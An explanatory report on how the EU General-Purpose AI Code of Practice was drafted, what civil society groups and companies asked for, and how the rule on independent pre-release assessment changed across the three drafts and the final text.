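# What civil society groups asked of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, and what the four texts gave them

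## The code of practice and how its four texts were written

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments by AI companies on documenting their models, respecting copyright and managing the gravest risks. It falls under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Thirteen independent experts wrote three drafts and a final text between October 2024 and July 2025, while companies, academics, public bodies and civil society groups commented.

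The civil society groups pressed in particular for independent assessment of models before release, access for outside researchers, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of serious incidents, public transparency, and a requirement that companies assess a broad range of risks. It is hard to judge how far they succeeded without knowing what the law already required and how the drafters worked.

### What the AI Act requires

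The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. They bind the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* gives providers of general-purpose AI models four duties. A provider must keep technical documentation of its model, including how the model was trained and tested, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must tell companies that build on the model enough to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model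 is also classed as having systemic risk.

That last category covers the most capable models. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to their "high-impact capabilities", with a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Computing power is a rough measure of danger, and the Commission can amend the threshold as the technology changes.

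For these models the EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four more duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

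The whole list is less than a page long. It leaves open who should carry out the evaluation, how many days count as undue delay, and whether the public can see any of the results. Most of the dispute over the code was about how to fill those gaps.

### What a code of practice is

EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the law. Laura Caroli's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that legislators chose a code of practice instead because AI safety was too young a field, few providers had the necessary expertise, and the ordinary procedure takes far longer than the twelve months available.

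Article 56 of the EU AI Act sets out the alternative. It tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice, which should cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. A code should contain commitments or measures, with key performance indicators (KPIs, measurable tests of compliance) "as appropriate", and should take account of everyone with an interest, including the people the models affect. The AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations, industry and academia "may support the process", which is a weaker role on paper.

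Signing the code is voluntary. Until a harmonised standard exists, signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that neither signs nor follows such a standard must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. However, the preambles of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) all include a clause in which signatories recognise that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

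The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that signatories get less administrative work and more legal certainty in return. The Commission also explains, in its questions and answers on the final text, that enforcement against signatories focuses on whether they keep to the code, so the exact wording matters more than the word "voluntary" suggests. The AI Office can check signatories against any safeguard in the code, but if a safeguard is missing, the office has to argue from the text of the Act alone. The drafters left room for that argument by stating in all three preambles that a missing measure does not absolve a provider of responsibility for systemic risks.

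The Commission could have set common rules itself if the code had not been finished by 2 August 2025 or was inadequate. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, published their assessment on 1 August 2025 and found the code adequate. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 so that the Commission assesses future versions, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

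### Who wrote the code, and how fast

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes the online meeting that opened the proceedings on 30 September, which nearly 1,000 people attended. By CSIS's figures, individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of the attendees, industry 21 percent and model providers 4 percent, which leaves at most about a tenth for everybody else, including civil society organisations.

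Participants joined one or more of four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, the second with identifying and assessing systemic risk, the third with technical ways of reducing it, and the fourth with governance, meaning how a company organises and answers for its risk management. The AI Office appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs to lead the groups. It chose them for their expertise and independence, and required that they have no financial interests in the matter. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert co-chaired the first group. Matthias Samwald chaired the second, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the third, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the fourth. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts, while the AI Office organised the process and gave legal advice.

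The fourth group mattered most for the six demands because the first draft covered five of them in its governance part: outside assessment, researcher access, incident reporting, whistleblowing and public transparency. The sixth, the list of risks, was in another part.

Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024, and civil society groups came to resent this arrangement. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its March 2025 account of the process, justifies the workshops on the grounds that the code is addressed mainly to providers.

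The calendar was tight from the start:

| Text | Published | Comments due | Written replies | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | 30 July 2024 | September 2024 | 427 | Questionnaire |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 | 22 measures, with sub-measures and open questions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 | 21 commitments, with measures and sample KPIs |
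| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | – | 18 commitments, with measures in separate documents and no KPIs |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | – | – | Three chapters with 40 measures |

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the chairs then had three weeks to read 354 replies and publish a second. In its opening statement, the chairs warned that suggestions included in the draft might not appear in the final code, and that they might not yet have worked on the passages that were unchanged. So if a clause stayed in the text from the first draft in November to the second in December, that is weak evidence that the chairs had decided to keep it. Changes in the third draft are better evidence of their decisions, because they had eight weeks between the close of comments and publication.

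The second round of comments ran across Christmas and the New Year. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) scheduled the third draft for the week of 17 February, but it came out on 11 March. The final text appeared on 10 July, ten weeks after the 2 May 2025 deadline in Article 56 and 23 days before providers' obligations began to apply. The Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process.

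Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, point out that the drafters were turning a law from the previous Commission's term into detailed rules while the new Commission was trying to simplify rules in general. In April 2025 the Commission published a plan to make Europe a leader in AI, which included cutting red tape. Several industries called for the Act itself to be paused, but in July the Commission refused to move the legal deadlines. This happened during the longest stretch of drafting, the fifteen weeks after 30 March, when the AI Office published no intermediate text. Comparing the third draft with the final text therefore shows what changed, but not in what order or at whose request.

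### How the form changed

Each text had a different build, and this complicates any comparison.

The chairs called the first draft "light in detail". It had measures, many of them with sub-measures, and KPIs were to follow later. The chairs also put boxes of open questions between the provisions. After the measure on independent experts, for instance, they asked what would make a third-party evaluator appropriate. Sentences from this draft that were later dropped are often closer to proposals for discussion than to withdrawn promises.

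In the second draft the chairs renamed the levels as commitments, then measures, then KPIs. They labelled the KPIs as preliminary; some were numerical and others descriptive. They also explained what they had changed and why. And they added a drafting principle that the first draft had lacked, that the code should recognise a less burdensome route where a provider can show it is at least as safe. This was obviously useful to providers, but there is also a safety argument for it. Nobody knew (or knows) the best way to test these models, and a rigid rule could keep a poor method in use.

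The third draft dropped the KPIs. The chairs wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and told participants not to expect KPIs in the final version. Article 56 permitted this, because it asks for indicators only "as appropriate". Both earlier drafts had also sketched a rule of the form "if a model has capability X, the provider must have safeguards Y in place", with indicators Z to track them. The third draft's drafting principles omit this example and keep only the general statement that commitments should be stricter where risks are higher. A KPI gives outsiders something definite to check, whereas a duty to report relies more on the company's description of its own conduct and the AI Office's willingness to question it.

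The third draft also separated the short list of commitments from the measures that detail them. It had two commitments for all providers and sixteen for providers of models with systemic risk, down from nineteen in the second draft. The final text has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. Only the Safety and Security chapter is limited to models with systemic risk, and it contains nearly everything that civil society groups fought over.

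The number of commitments could fall from one draft to the next without anything disappearing. The taxonomy of systemic risks was Measure 6 in the first draft and Commitment 3 in the second, and in the third the chairs moved the list of risks to an appendix. Elsewhere, a heading stays while the text under it shrinks, or a firm duty becomes one example among several. The verb is often the best guide to whether a provision is binding. Under one sub-measure of the first draft's copyright rules, signatories "will only employ" web crawlers that obey a website's instructions, which is binding. Under another, they "are encouraged" to name a contact for complaints, which is optional.

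It is therefore fairest to call a promise kept if the final text still has a commitment of similar force, softened if the commitment is now conditional, narrower or only an example, and dropped if it is absent.

### What the drafters could not do

The chairs could not make law. A code under Article 56 can spell out duties already in the Act but cannot add to them, and the European Commission says the final text neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones.

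Companies and their advisers objected from the beginning that the code went further than the Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19*, a law firm's overview of the first draft, described it as introducing obligations that the Act did not contain. When the final text came out, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, complained of a "disproportionate burden" and said the code was only meant to clarify how to comply, in a statement quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). Civil society groups read Articles 53 and 55 as a minimum, because the code has to cover "at least" those articles. Since the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights and public health, on their reading a code that passes over either does too little.

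Neither reading is enough on its own, because it is hard to distinguish specifying a duty from inventing one when the duty is as general as "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". But the Act supported some of the six demands better than others, as the references in the first draft show. Incident reporting rests on an explicit duty in Article 55. For whistleblowing, the chairs could cite Article 87, which applies the EU's existing whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. They had only the general risk duty and a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, to support independent assessment. They cited no provision for the publication of safety documents, and a provider could fairly object that Article 55 provides for reporting to authorities and for keeping trade secrets confidential.

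## What civil society groups asked for, and what companies asked for instead

Some of the groups that commented on the code work mainly on the safety of advanced AI. They wanted outsiders to check the companies' testing and employees to be able to report dangers. Others work on human rights, consumer protection or children's welfare, and mostly wanted companies to look for a wider range of harms and publish more of what they found. By spring 2025 several groups were asking for both sets of changes.

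### The demands and who made them

*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) makes the fullest case for outside testing. Lisa Soder worked at the think tank interface, which published the statement, and Amin Oueslati at The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. They argued that a company testing its own model has a conflict of interest, and that this is worse for AI models than for most products because the tester has so much discretion over the method and therefore many ways to tilt the result. They pointed out that EU law already requires outside checks of medical devices and machinery, and yearly scrutiny of the largest online platforms, although platform auditing was also a new field. They wanted third-party assessment by default, with an exemption only for a provider that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. They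 also asked the AI Office to accredit assessors, and governments to help fund a market for their services.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, also considered independent assessment critical. Its director, Gaia Marcus, welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. But she judged the safeguards "considerably diluted" since the first draft, with a narrower range of risks and apparently weaker protection for whistleblowers. She also complained more generally that the code mostly described what companies were already doing, so it would help them comply without raising standards much. Even so, she called the draft significant progress.

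Among the rights groups, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy organisation, commented on all three drafts and changed its demands very little. In its comments on the first draft, it asked for risk assessments before deployment for every general-purpose model, and for the code to list "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk. CAIDP counted 30 uses of phrases such as "are encouraged" in the second draft and asked for firm duties instead. It also asked for companies to publish their risk assessments and for independent evaluation protocols. After the third draft, it was still asking the chairs to replace "encouraged" with "commit to".

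The other rights groups objected strongly to the third draft because it left companies free to decide whether to assess most risks to fundamental rights. The European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the chairs had read the Act's definition of systemic risk too narrowly. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter, made a similar protest, emphasising children's safety. *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), by BEUC, the umbrella body for Europe's consumer organisations, covered only transparency and the list of systemic risks.

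The requests of rights groups and safety groups overlapped. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and other evidence, objected to making the assessment of rights risks optional, as other rights groups did. It also demanded "robust third-party assessments by default", the safety groups' main request, and borrowed the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about codifying existing practice.

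The Dutch organisation ALLAI took the strictest position. Its *GPAI Code of Practice*, written after the final text appeared, repeats its argument from the drafting period that no systemic risk is acceptable in principle, and that companies should certainly not decide which risks are acceptable. Taken literally, that would block the release of almost any highly capable model, since nobody can show that such a model carries no systemic risk. ALLAI's narrower demand is easier to defend. If a company is allowed to judge a risk acceptable, ALLAI wants it to show what public benefit justifies taking that risk.

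| Demand | Group | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party assessment by default, with a four-week search before any exemption | interface and The Future Society (staff members) | Soder and Oueslati, March 2025 |
| Third-party assessment by default | WITNESS | WITNESS, comments on the third draft |
| Independent evaluation protocols | CAIDP | CAIDP, comments on the second draft |
| Stronger whistleblower protection than in the third draft | Ada Lovelace Institute | Ada Lovelace Institute, response to the third draft |
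| Published risk assessments | CAIDP | CAIDP, comments on the second draft |
| More transparency | BEUC, WITNESS | BEUC and WITNESS, comments on the third draft |
| Mandatory assessment of risks to fundamental rights | CDT Europe, CAIDP, WITNESS, signatories of the joint letter | CDT, CAIDP, WITNESS and 5Rights Foundation, all on the third draft |
| No company discretion over which systemic risks are acceptable | ALLAI | ALLAI, on the final text |

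Two of the six demands, researcher access and incident reporting, are missing from the table. Neither Soder and Oueslati nor the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for them in spring 2025, and WITNESS mentioned the incident provisions only to acknowledge that the draft made some effort. The groups probably had less reason to press for incident reporting because the Act already required it. Their written submissions to the AI Office may have gone further than these public statements. Still, the lack of public demands makes it harder to trace changes in those two provisions to anyone's campaign.

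### The companies' case

The companies' main objection was that the code imposed duties the legislators had considered and rejected. On the day the second draft came out, the trade body CCIA Europe named two such ideas in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers, and warned that the code could become "an undemocratic vehicle". The objection is serious, because thirteen appointed experts have no mandate to restore a duty that elected legislators rejected.

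Microsoft made the argument in most detail, in two papers that do not carry its name. The Bundestag Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), a Microsoft Deutschland GmbH entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, shows that the company wrote them. It sent the first paper to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025 and the second on 8 April, nine days after the deadline for comments on the third draft. The ministry was not writing the code, but Germany has a seat on the AI Board, which would have to assess it.

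In the April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft argued that the code could encourage outside assessment but not require it, because a recital of the Act lets providers choose internal or external testing as appropriate. The recital does count against requiring external testing in every case. It less clearly prevents the code from specifying when external testing is appropriate, which is roughly what the drafts tried to do.

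Microsoft's other legal point was that a model is different from an AI system, meaning a finished product built on a model, and that the Act regulates high-risk systems separately. Microsoft therefore wanted the code to leave out risks that depend mostly on how somebody else builds or uses a product, since the model's developer can't measure or control them well. Rights groups thought the code should cover these risks, because if the model's developer does not check for discrimination, the job falls to thousands of smaller companies that know far less about the model.

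Microsoft also called AI evaluation "nascent", with few expert outside assessors and no settled criteria for judging whether their tests were valid. It thought some rules would freeze immature methods in place. The second draft proposed that providers commit a set percentage of engineering hours to some of the work, and in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* Microsoft replied that this would reward labour over better tools and automation. It also objected to formal qualifications for evaluators, such as a PhD, because nobody had shown that they predicted good testing.

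Soder and Oueslati accepted that the field was young, which is why they proposed the four-week exemption. But they expected that a firm requirement would produce the assessors, since few people will start a testing company without customers. The immaturity of the science is also a reason not to rely on the companies' own tests, which are no easier to validate than external ones. Microsoft had a stronger argument about capacity, because requiring reviews before there are enough competent assessors can lead to cursory ones that reassure people without finding much.

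Companies raised trade secrets from the beginning. In the consultation before drafting, the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents nearly 400 companies, favoured model cards (short standard documents that describe a model) and cautioned against rigid rules that could expose secrets or security weaknesses. Microsoft did not want to document how a model's architecture departed from standard practice, or each stage of training. It also resisted giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, with computing power and engineering support, and said that companies at the time gave access only to selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules.

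Companies also feared having to wait for outsiders before releasing a model. An unsigned paper in the German register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warned that mandatory third-party assessments would create "bottlenecks". Microsoft wanted the code to recognise outside scrutiny after release, through independent research and bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws), as an alternative to those assessments. It also opposed a provision in the third draft that would have required providers to send the AI Office their risk forecasts and plans four weeks after notifying it of a model. Microsoft said most models would still be in training at that point, so the information would be incomplete and possibly misleading. That objection is fair, but a regulator that learns of a danger only at launch has little time to act.

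The third draft met some of these objections, but the trade bodies were not satisfied. Kroet's Euronews report, *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, quoted CCIA as saying that "serious issues remain", including threats to trade secrets and "burdensome external risk assessments". DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, found the draft somewhat improved but regretted that it still included third-party assessment. In *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), fifteen digital and industry associations, including Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum, called the draft "encouraging" but insufficient, and out of step with the Commission's plans for simpler regulation. They also worried that European companies that modify other people's models did not know which duties they would have.

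Soder and Oueslati argued that mandatory testing would help those same small companies. A start-up has no leverage to demand safety certificates from a large AI company, they said, so testing would give it information it could not get by bargaining. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited an Epoch AI analysis that about 25 models would fall under the systemic-risk rules, and the drafters' estimate that the rules would cover 5 to 15 companies at any time. It estimated that compliance would cost a small fraction of what developers spend on computing power to train such a model.

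Companies did not all want the same thing. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, complained in its *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft reduced transparency overall and that this would hurt smaller players.

### Who could reach the chairs

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers in the process. This was true by head count. The main evidence against Google's complaint is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, published on 30 April 2025. It draws on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous.

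Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, so the report is not a neutral audit, but most of its account of the meetings is concrete. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half the reported list of invitees to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations were not invited. According to the report's sources, the AI Office had promised them minutes of these workshops but did not send any. In the ordinary meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online platform and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meeting. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, said they could react only with emojis.

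Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own, and got one on 24 March 2025, after the third draft and six days before comments closed. Van der Geest recalled being told there that only minor changes were still possible. BEUC thanked the chairs for the workshop and for their openness throughout, but acknowledged that there was limited scope for substantial changes. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the whole arrangement as a possible compromise, in which civil society got a place the Act did not guarantee and providers got direct access.

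Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the accusation, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). This is accurate for written comments and working groups, but hard to reconcile with the provider workshops, which the Commission itself had announced and defended. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists those workshops, along with the survey and the working groups, among the ways the chairs took feedback. The Commission could have made a better defence by arguing that the people who must carry out a technical rule know things about it that others do not. That would justify hearing providers at length, but it would not explain why other participants could not read the minutes.

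Both sides complained about speed. CCIA counted only ten working days to review the first draft. The European Writers' Council, which represents authors, called the procedure flawed and favourable to industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). The short deadlines were harder on many non-profits, which relied on one or two people for the entire process, than on large companies, which can put a policy team on a long draft. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they feared the text would get worse without them, even though their presence helped to legitimise it.

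Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl separately objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). They found that Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, that Accenture, a partner of several model providers, had bought Intellera, and that CEPS counted the largest US technology companies among its paying members. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reported that the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU bodies. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns.

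The consultants organised meetings but did not write the code. According to insiders, they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. There were hundreds of replies to read in a few weeks, so a summary could matter a good deal. But the investigation does not show that the consultants slanted any summaries, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

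The most serious allegation is that leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text late in the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made it on 30 June 2025 in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a senior Commission official, so he may have been well placed to know, but they gave no source. ALLAI also described multiple closed-door workshops with providers near the end, after the open rounds of comment. If Nemitz and Oueslati are right, providers could respond to the current wording during months when everyone else had only the March draft.

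The companies also had the advantage of being able to refuse to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the final text, that it would not sign, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission had let the number of signatures become the measure of success, which gave every potential signatory bargaining power. They thought this unnecessary, because the Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and the Commission can give a code general validity through a formal act.

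### Washington and the European Parliament

The US government took the companies' side. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" the technology. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for AI, promised at the same summit that the code would create no "extra burden". In April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, which the Commission confirmed receiving. According to Bloomberg, as cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the letter called the code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in applying the Act.

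After the third draft, a group of members of the European Parliament pushed the other way, writing to Virkkunen in alarm that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports seven signatories, all rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs, the members who negotiated the Act for Parliament and its political groups. Corporate Europe Observatory counts eight, including former members. The letter weakens CCIA's account of experts overriding the legislators, because some of those legislators were complaining that the experts' draft fell short of the law. It does not refute that account, because the letter concerned the list of risks, whereas CCIA's main example was third-party assessment, and because Parliament shares the power to legislate with the member states.

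More than 40 academics and civil society organisations, including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 25 June, fifteen days before the final text came out. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code as Nobel Laureates Warn* reports that they asked for mandatory third-party testing and an AI Safety unit of 100 staff.

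### How far influence can be shown

So many people pressed for changes to the code that asking most forcefully for a change doesn't show that a group brought it about. The best evidence would be the chairs' own statements. Where they say in the second draft's explanations that comments led them to alter a provision, there is little reason to doubt them, but they may not say whose comments. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also credits hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society, but this general acknowledgement doesn't show whose requests succeeded.

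A match between a demand and later wording is weaker evidence of influence, although some matches are stronger than others. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had asked in identical words for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The third draft did exactly that. Because the request was so specific, it is reasonable to suspect influence. Still, the chairs could have reached the same result from their own reading of the Act, which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. Microsoft also asked the drafters in April to take harmful manipulation off the mandatory list, but the final text kept it there.

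Other matches between a request and the final text don't show whose request shaped it. For example, the final text excuses a provider from external evaluation if it cannot find a suitable evaluator. Microsoft had wanted the code to encourage outside assessment only where the provider could find qualified assessors. Soder and Oueslati, who wanted the strictest of the proposed rules, had also proposed an exemption for a failed search.

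A group's own claim of success is the weakest evidence that it influenced the code. The European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM Europe TPC), a professional society, announced that the second draft had integrated eight of its twelve recommendations on the first. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, likewise describes its recommendations as "reflected in the finalized Code" in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. Both statements may well be true, but a recommendation that dozens of others also made will often be reflected in the code whether or not a particular group submits it. Organisations also like to show results to their members and funders.

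Claims of defeat should be treated with the same caution. When the final text appeared, CCIA Europe (2025) said that signatories would be worse off than companies that did not sign. WITNESS, in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, called the text more balanced than the drafts but was still concerned that private interests had come before civil society's requests. Both organisations expected to lobby over later versions of the code, so neither had much to gain by sounding satisfied.

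## Independent assessment before a model is released

The chairs rewrote the rule on outside testing in every round of drafting. In March 2025, after three drafts, interface (2025) still called the question "fiercely contested". The drafts differed mainly in whether a provider had to justify skipping outside tests or a regulator had to justify asking for them.

### The first draft

Under Measure 17.1 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of their models with systemic risk. The chairs suggested the AI Office and third-party evaluators as testers. The testing was meant to assess the risks more accurately and to reassure people outside the company. It could include a review of evidence the company had gathered itself. Under a separate provision, qualified third parties would validate the key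 results of a company's own evaluations, especially for the most severe risks.

This was the only one of the four texts without an explicit exemption, so campaigners could later point to it as the strongest version. It was also the hardest to enforce, because the chairs did not say how much testing was sufficient, and the general commitment above Measure 17.1 applied only "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers". A provider that gave one outside expert an afternoon with the model could have claimed to comply, and the AI Office would have had little basis beyond the word "sufficient" for disputing the claim.

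The chairs treated most of this as unsettled. They asked when outside assessment before release was appropriate, when it would be unnecessary or counterproductive, and how deep the testers' access should be. They also asked who would be a suitable evaluator, given the "current immaturity of the industry", and whether the AI Office could help smaller providers find one.

A recital in the same draft already contained the idea behind the later exemptions. It said providers had less need for comprehensive measures if there was good reason to believe a new model had the same high-impact capabilities as models already deployed safely. This was a general remark about proportionality in November 2024, but a month later it had become the main way for a provider to avoid outside testing.

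### The second draft and the fear of pre-approval

In Measure 16.1 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs limited the duty to particular risks. A signatory needed outside assessors for a risk in two situations:

- it could not provide sufficient evidence that its model added no risk beyond that of models with systemic risk already on the EU market;
- it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk properly itself, for example because the work required sensitive national security information.

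A provider could supply the evidence by showing that the new model was similar to an existing one. Under the chairs' strict definition, architecture, training, computing power, capabilities, safeguards and several other features had to match so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect a very similar risk profile. In practice, the provider would have had to guess what those researchers would expect or ask the AI Office, as the draft allowed. Providers could also use other kinds of evidence, which the chairs did not limit.

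The provider therefore collected the evidence, judged whether it was sufficient, and explained its conclusion in the Model Report, which was due only at release. If the AI Office disagreed, it would probably say so only after the model was on sale. The chairs set no numerical target for this measure, though they set targets for many others in this draft, including one for the share of evaluations that had been reproduced.

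The chairs explained that some respondents to the first draft wanted stricter requirements, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers said that there were too few evaluators, that the tests might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could lead to a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which no model could go on sale without an outsider's consent. The chairs answered that signatories remained free to disagree with their assessors. They also presented the two conditions as their interpretation of Recital 114, which allows both internal and external testing. But the second draft left it mostly to the provider to decide which was appropriate.

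The draft improved the position of assessors once a provider had hired them. Assessors needed expertise in the particular risk, secure handling of information, and contractual guarantees of impartiality. Signatories had to give them enough access, information, time and resources, and let them report their results independently. A signatory that rejected an assessor's conclusions had to record the disagreement in its Model Report. The chairs pointed out that assessors did not have to be based in the EU, so a provider could use British or American ones.

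### The third draft: was it harder to opt out?

The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third draft made it "harder for providers to self-exclude" from outside assessment. Comparing the two texts mostly supports this.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* committed signatories to outside assessment before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". This reversed the default in the second draft, under which a provider needed outside assessors only if its evidence fell short. Measure II.11.1 of the third draft required them for every systemic risk the provider had identified, unless the whole model qualified for an exemption.

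To qualify, a provider had to compare its model with another that was already on the market, had no known serious flaws, and was transparent enough for the provider to know its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. Few companies know this much about a rival's closed model, so most comparisons would be with the provider's own models or with fully open ones. The new model could not have additional capabilities or types of input and output, or score higher on any relevant benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). If it scored higher on even one, the provider needed outside assessors for all the risks.

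The rules for providers that could not find an assessor also became stricter. The second draft let a provider rely on its own tests after a "good faith effort" to find assessors. The third draft specified what a proper effort might include, such as a public call lasting at least two weeks. A provider that found nobody had to count the missing assessment as an additional source of risk when deciding whether the model was safe enough to release.

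However, the chairs also gave providers new ways to avoid the duty. It would start only on 2 November 2025, three months after the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply. The chairs described this as a grace period, because they were still hearing that the evaluation industry was not ready. A model released before 2 May 2025 could serve as the standard of comparison without having gone through the code's risk assessment. Models derived directly from a safe one, for example by compressing it, were separately exempt. The chairs also confirmed that a provider could reject an evaluator who would not agree to protect its trade secrets, even if this left it with no evaluator.

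Only the last of these exemptions would have helped a company that released a clearly more capable model in 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute was right in that case. The exemptions mattered more for cheaper versions of existing models and for anything released before November 2025.

The third draft also dropped the duty to record in the Model Report any disagreement between a provider and its assessors. Providers would instead state whether and how the assessors had informed the decision to release the model, which allows a much shorter answer.

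### The final text

The chairs and vice-chairs of the three safety groups (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) put the final rule in Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The rule is as binding as the rest of the chapter, because Measure 3.2 requires signatories to evaluate their models as Appendix 3 describes. In addition to running its own tests, a signatory "will ensure" that qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless one of two exemptions applies.

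Under the first exemption, a signatory needs no outside evaluator for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to it. The second covers a signatory that searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifies those it identifies, but fails to appoint any. The signatory must then account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

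Twenty business days is twice as long as in the third draft and matches the four weeks that Soder and Oueslati had proposed for the search, but the chairs gave it as an example and set no minimum. The third draft exempted providers that failed to "identify" a qualified assessor, while the final text exempts those that fail to "appoint" one. A company that finds three suitable evaluators but can't agree terms with any of them has identified evaluators without appointing one. The AI Office could object that such a company did not make a real effort, although the text does not specify what terms an evaluator may reasonably refuse.

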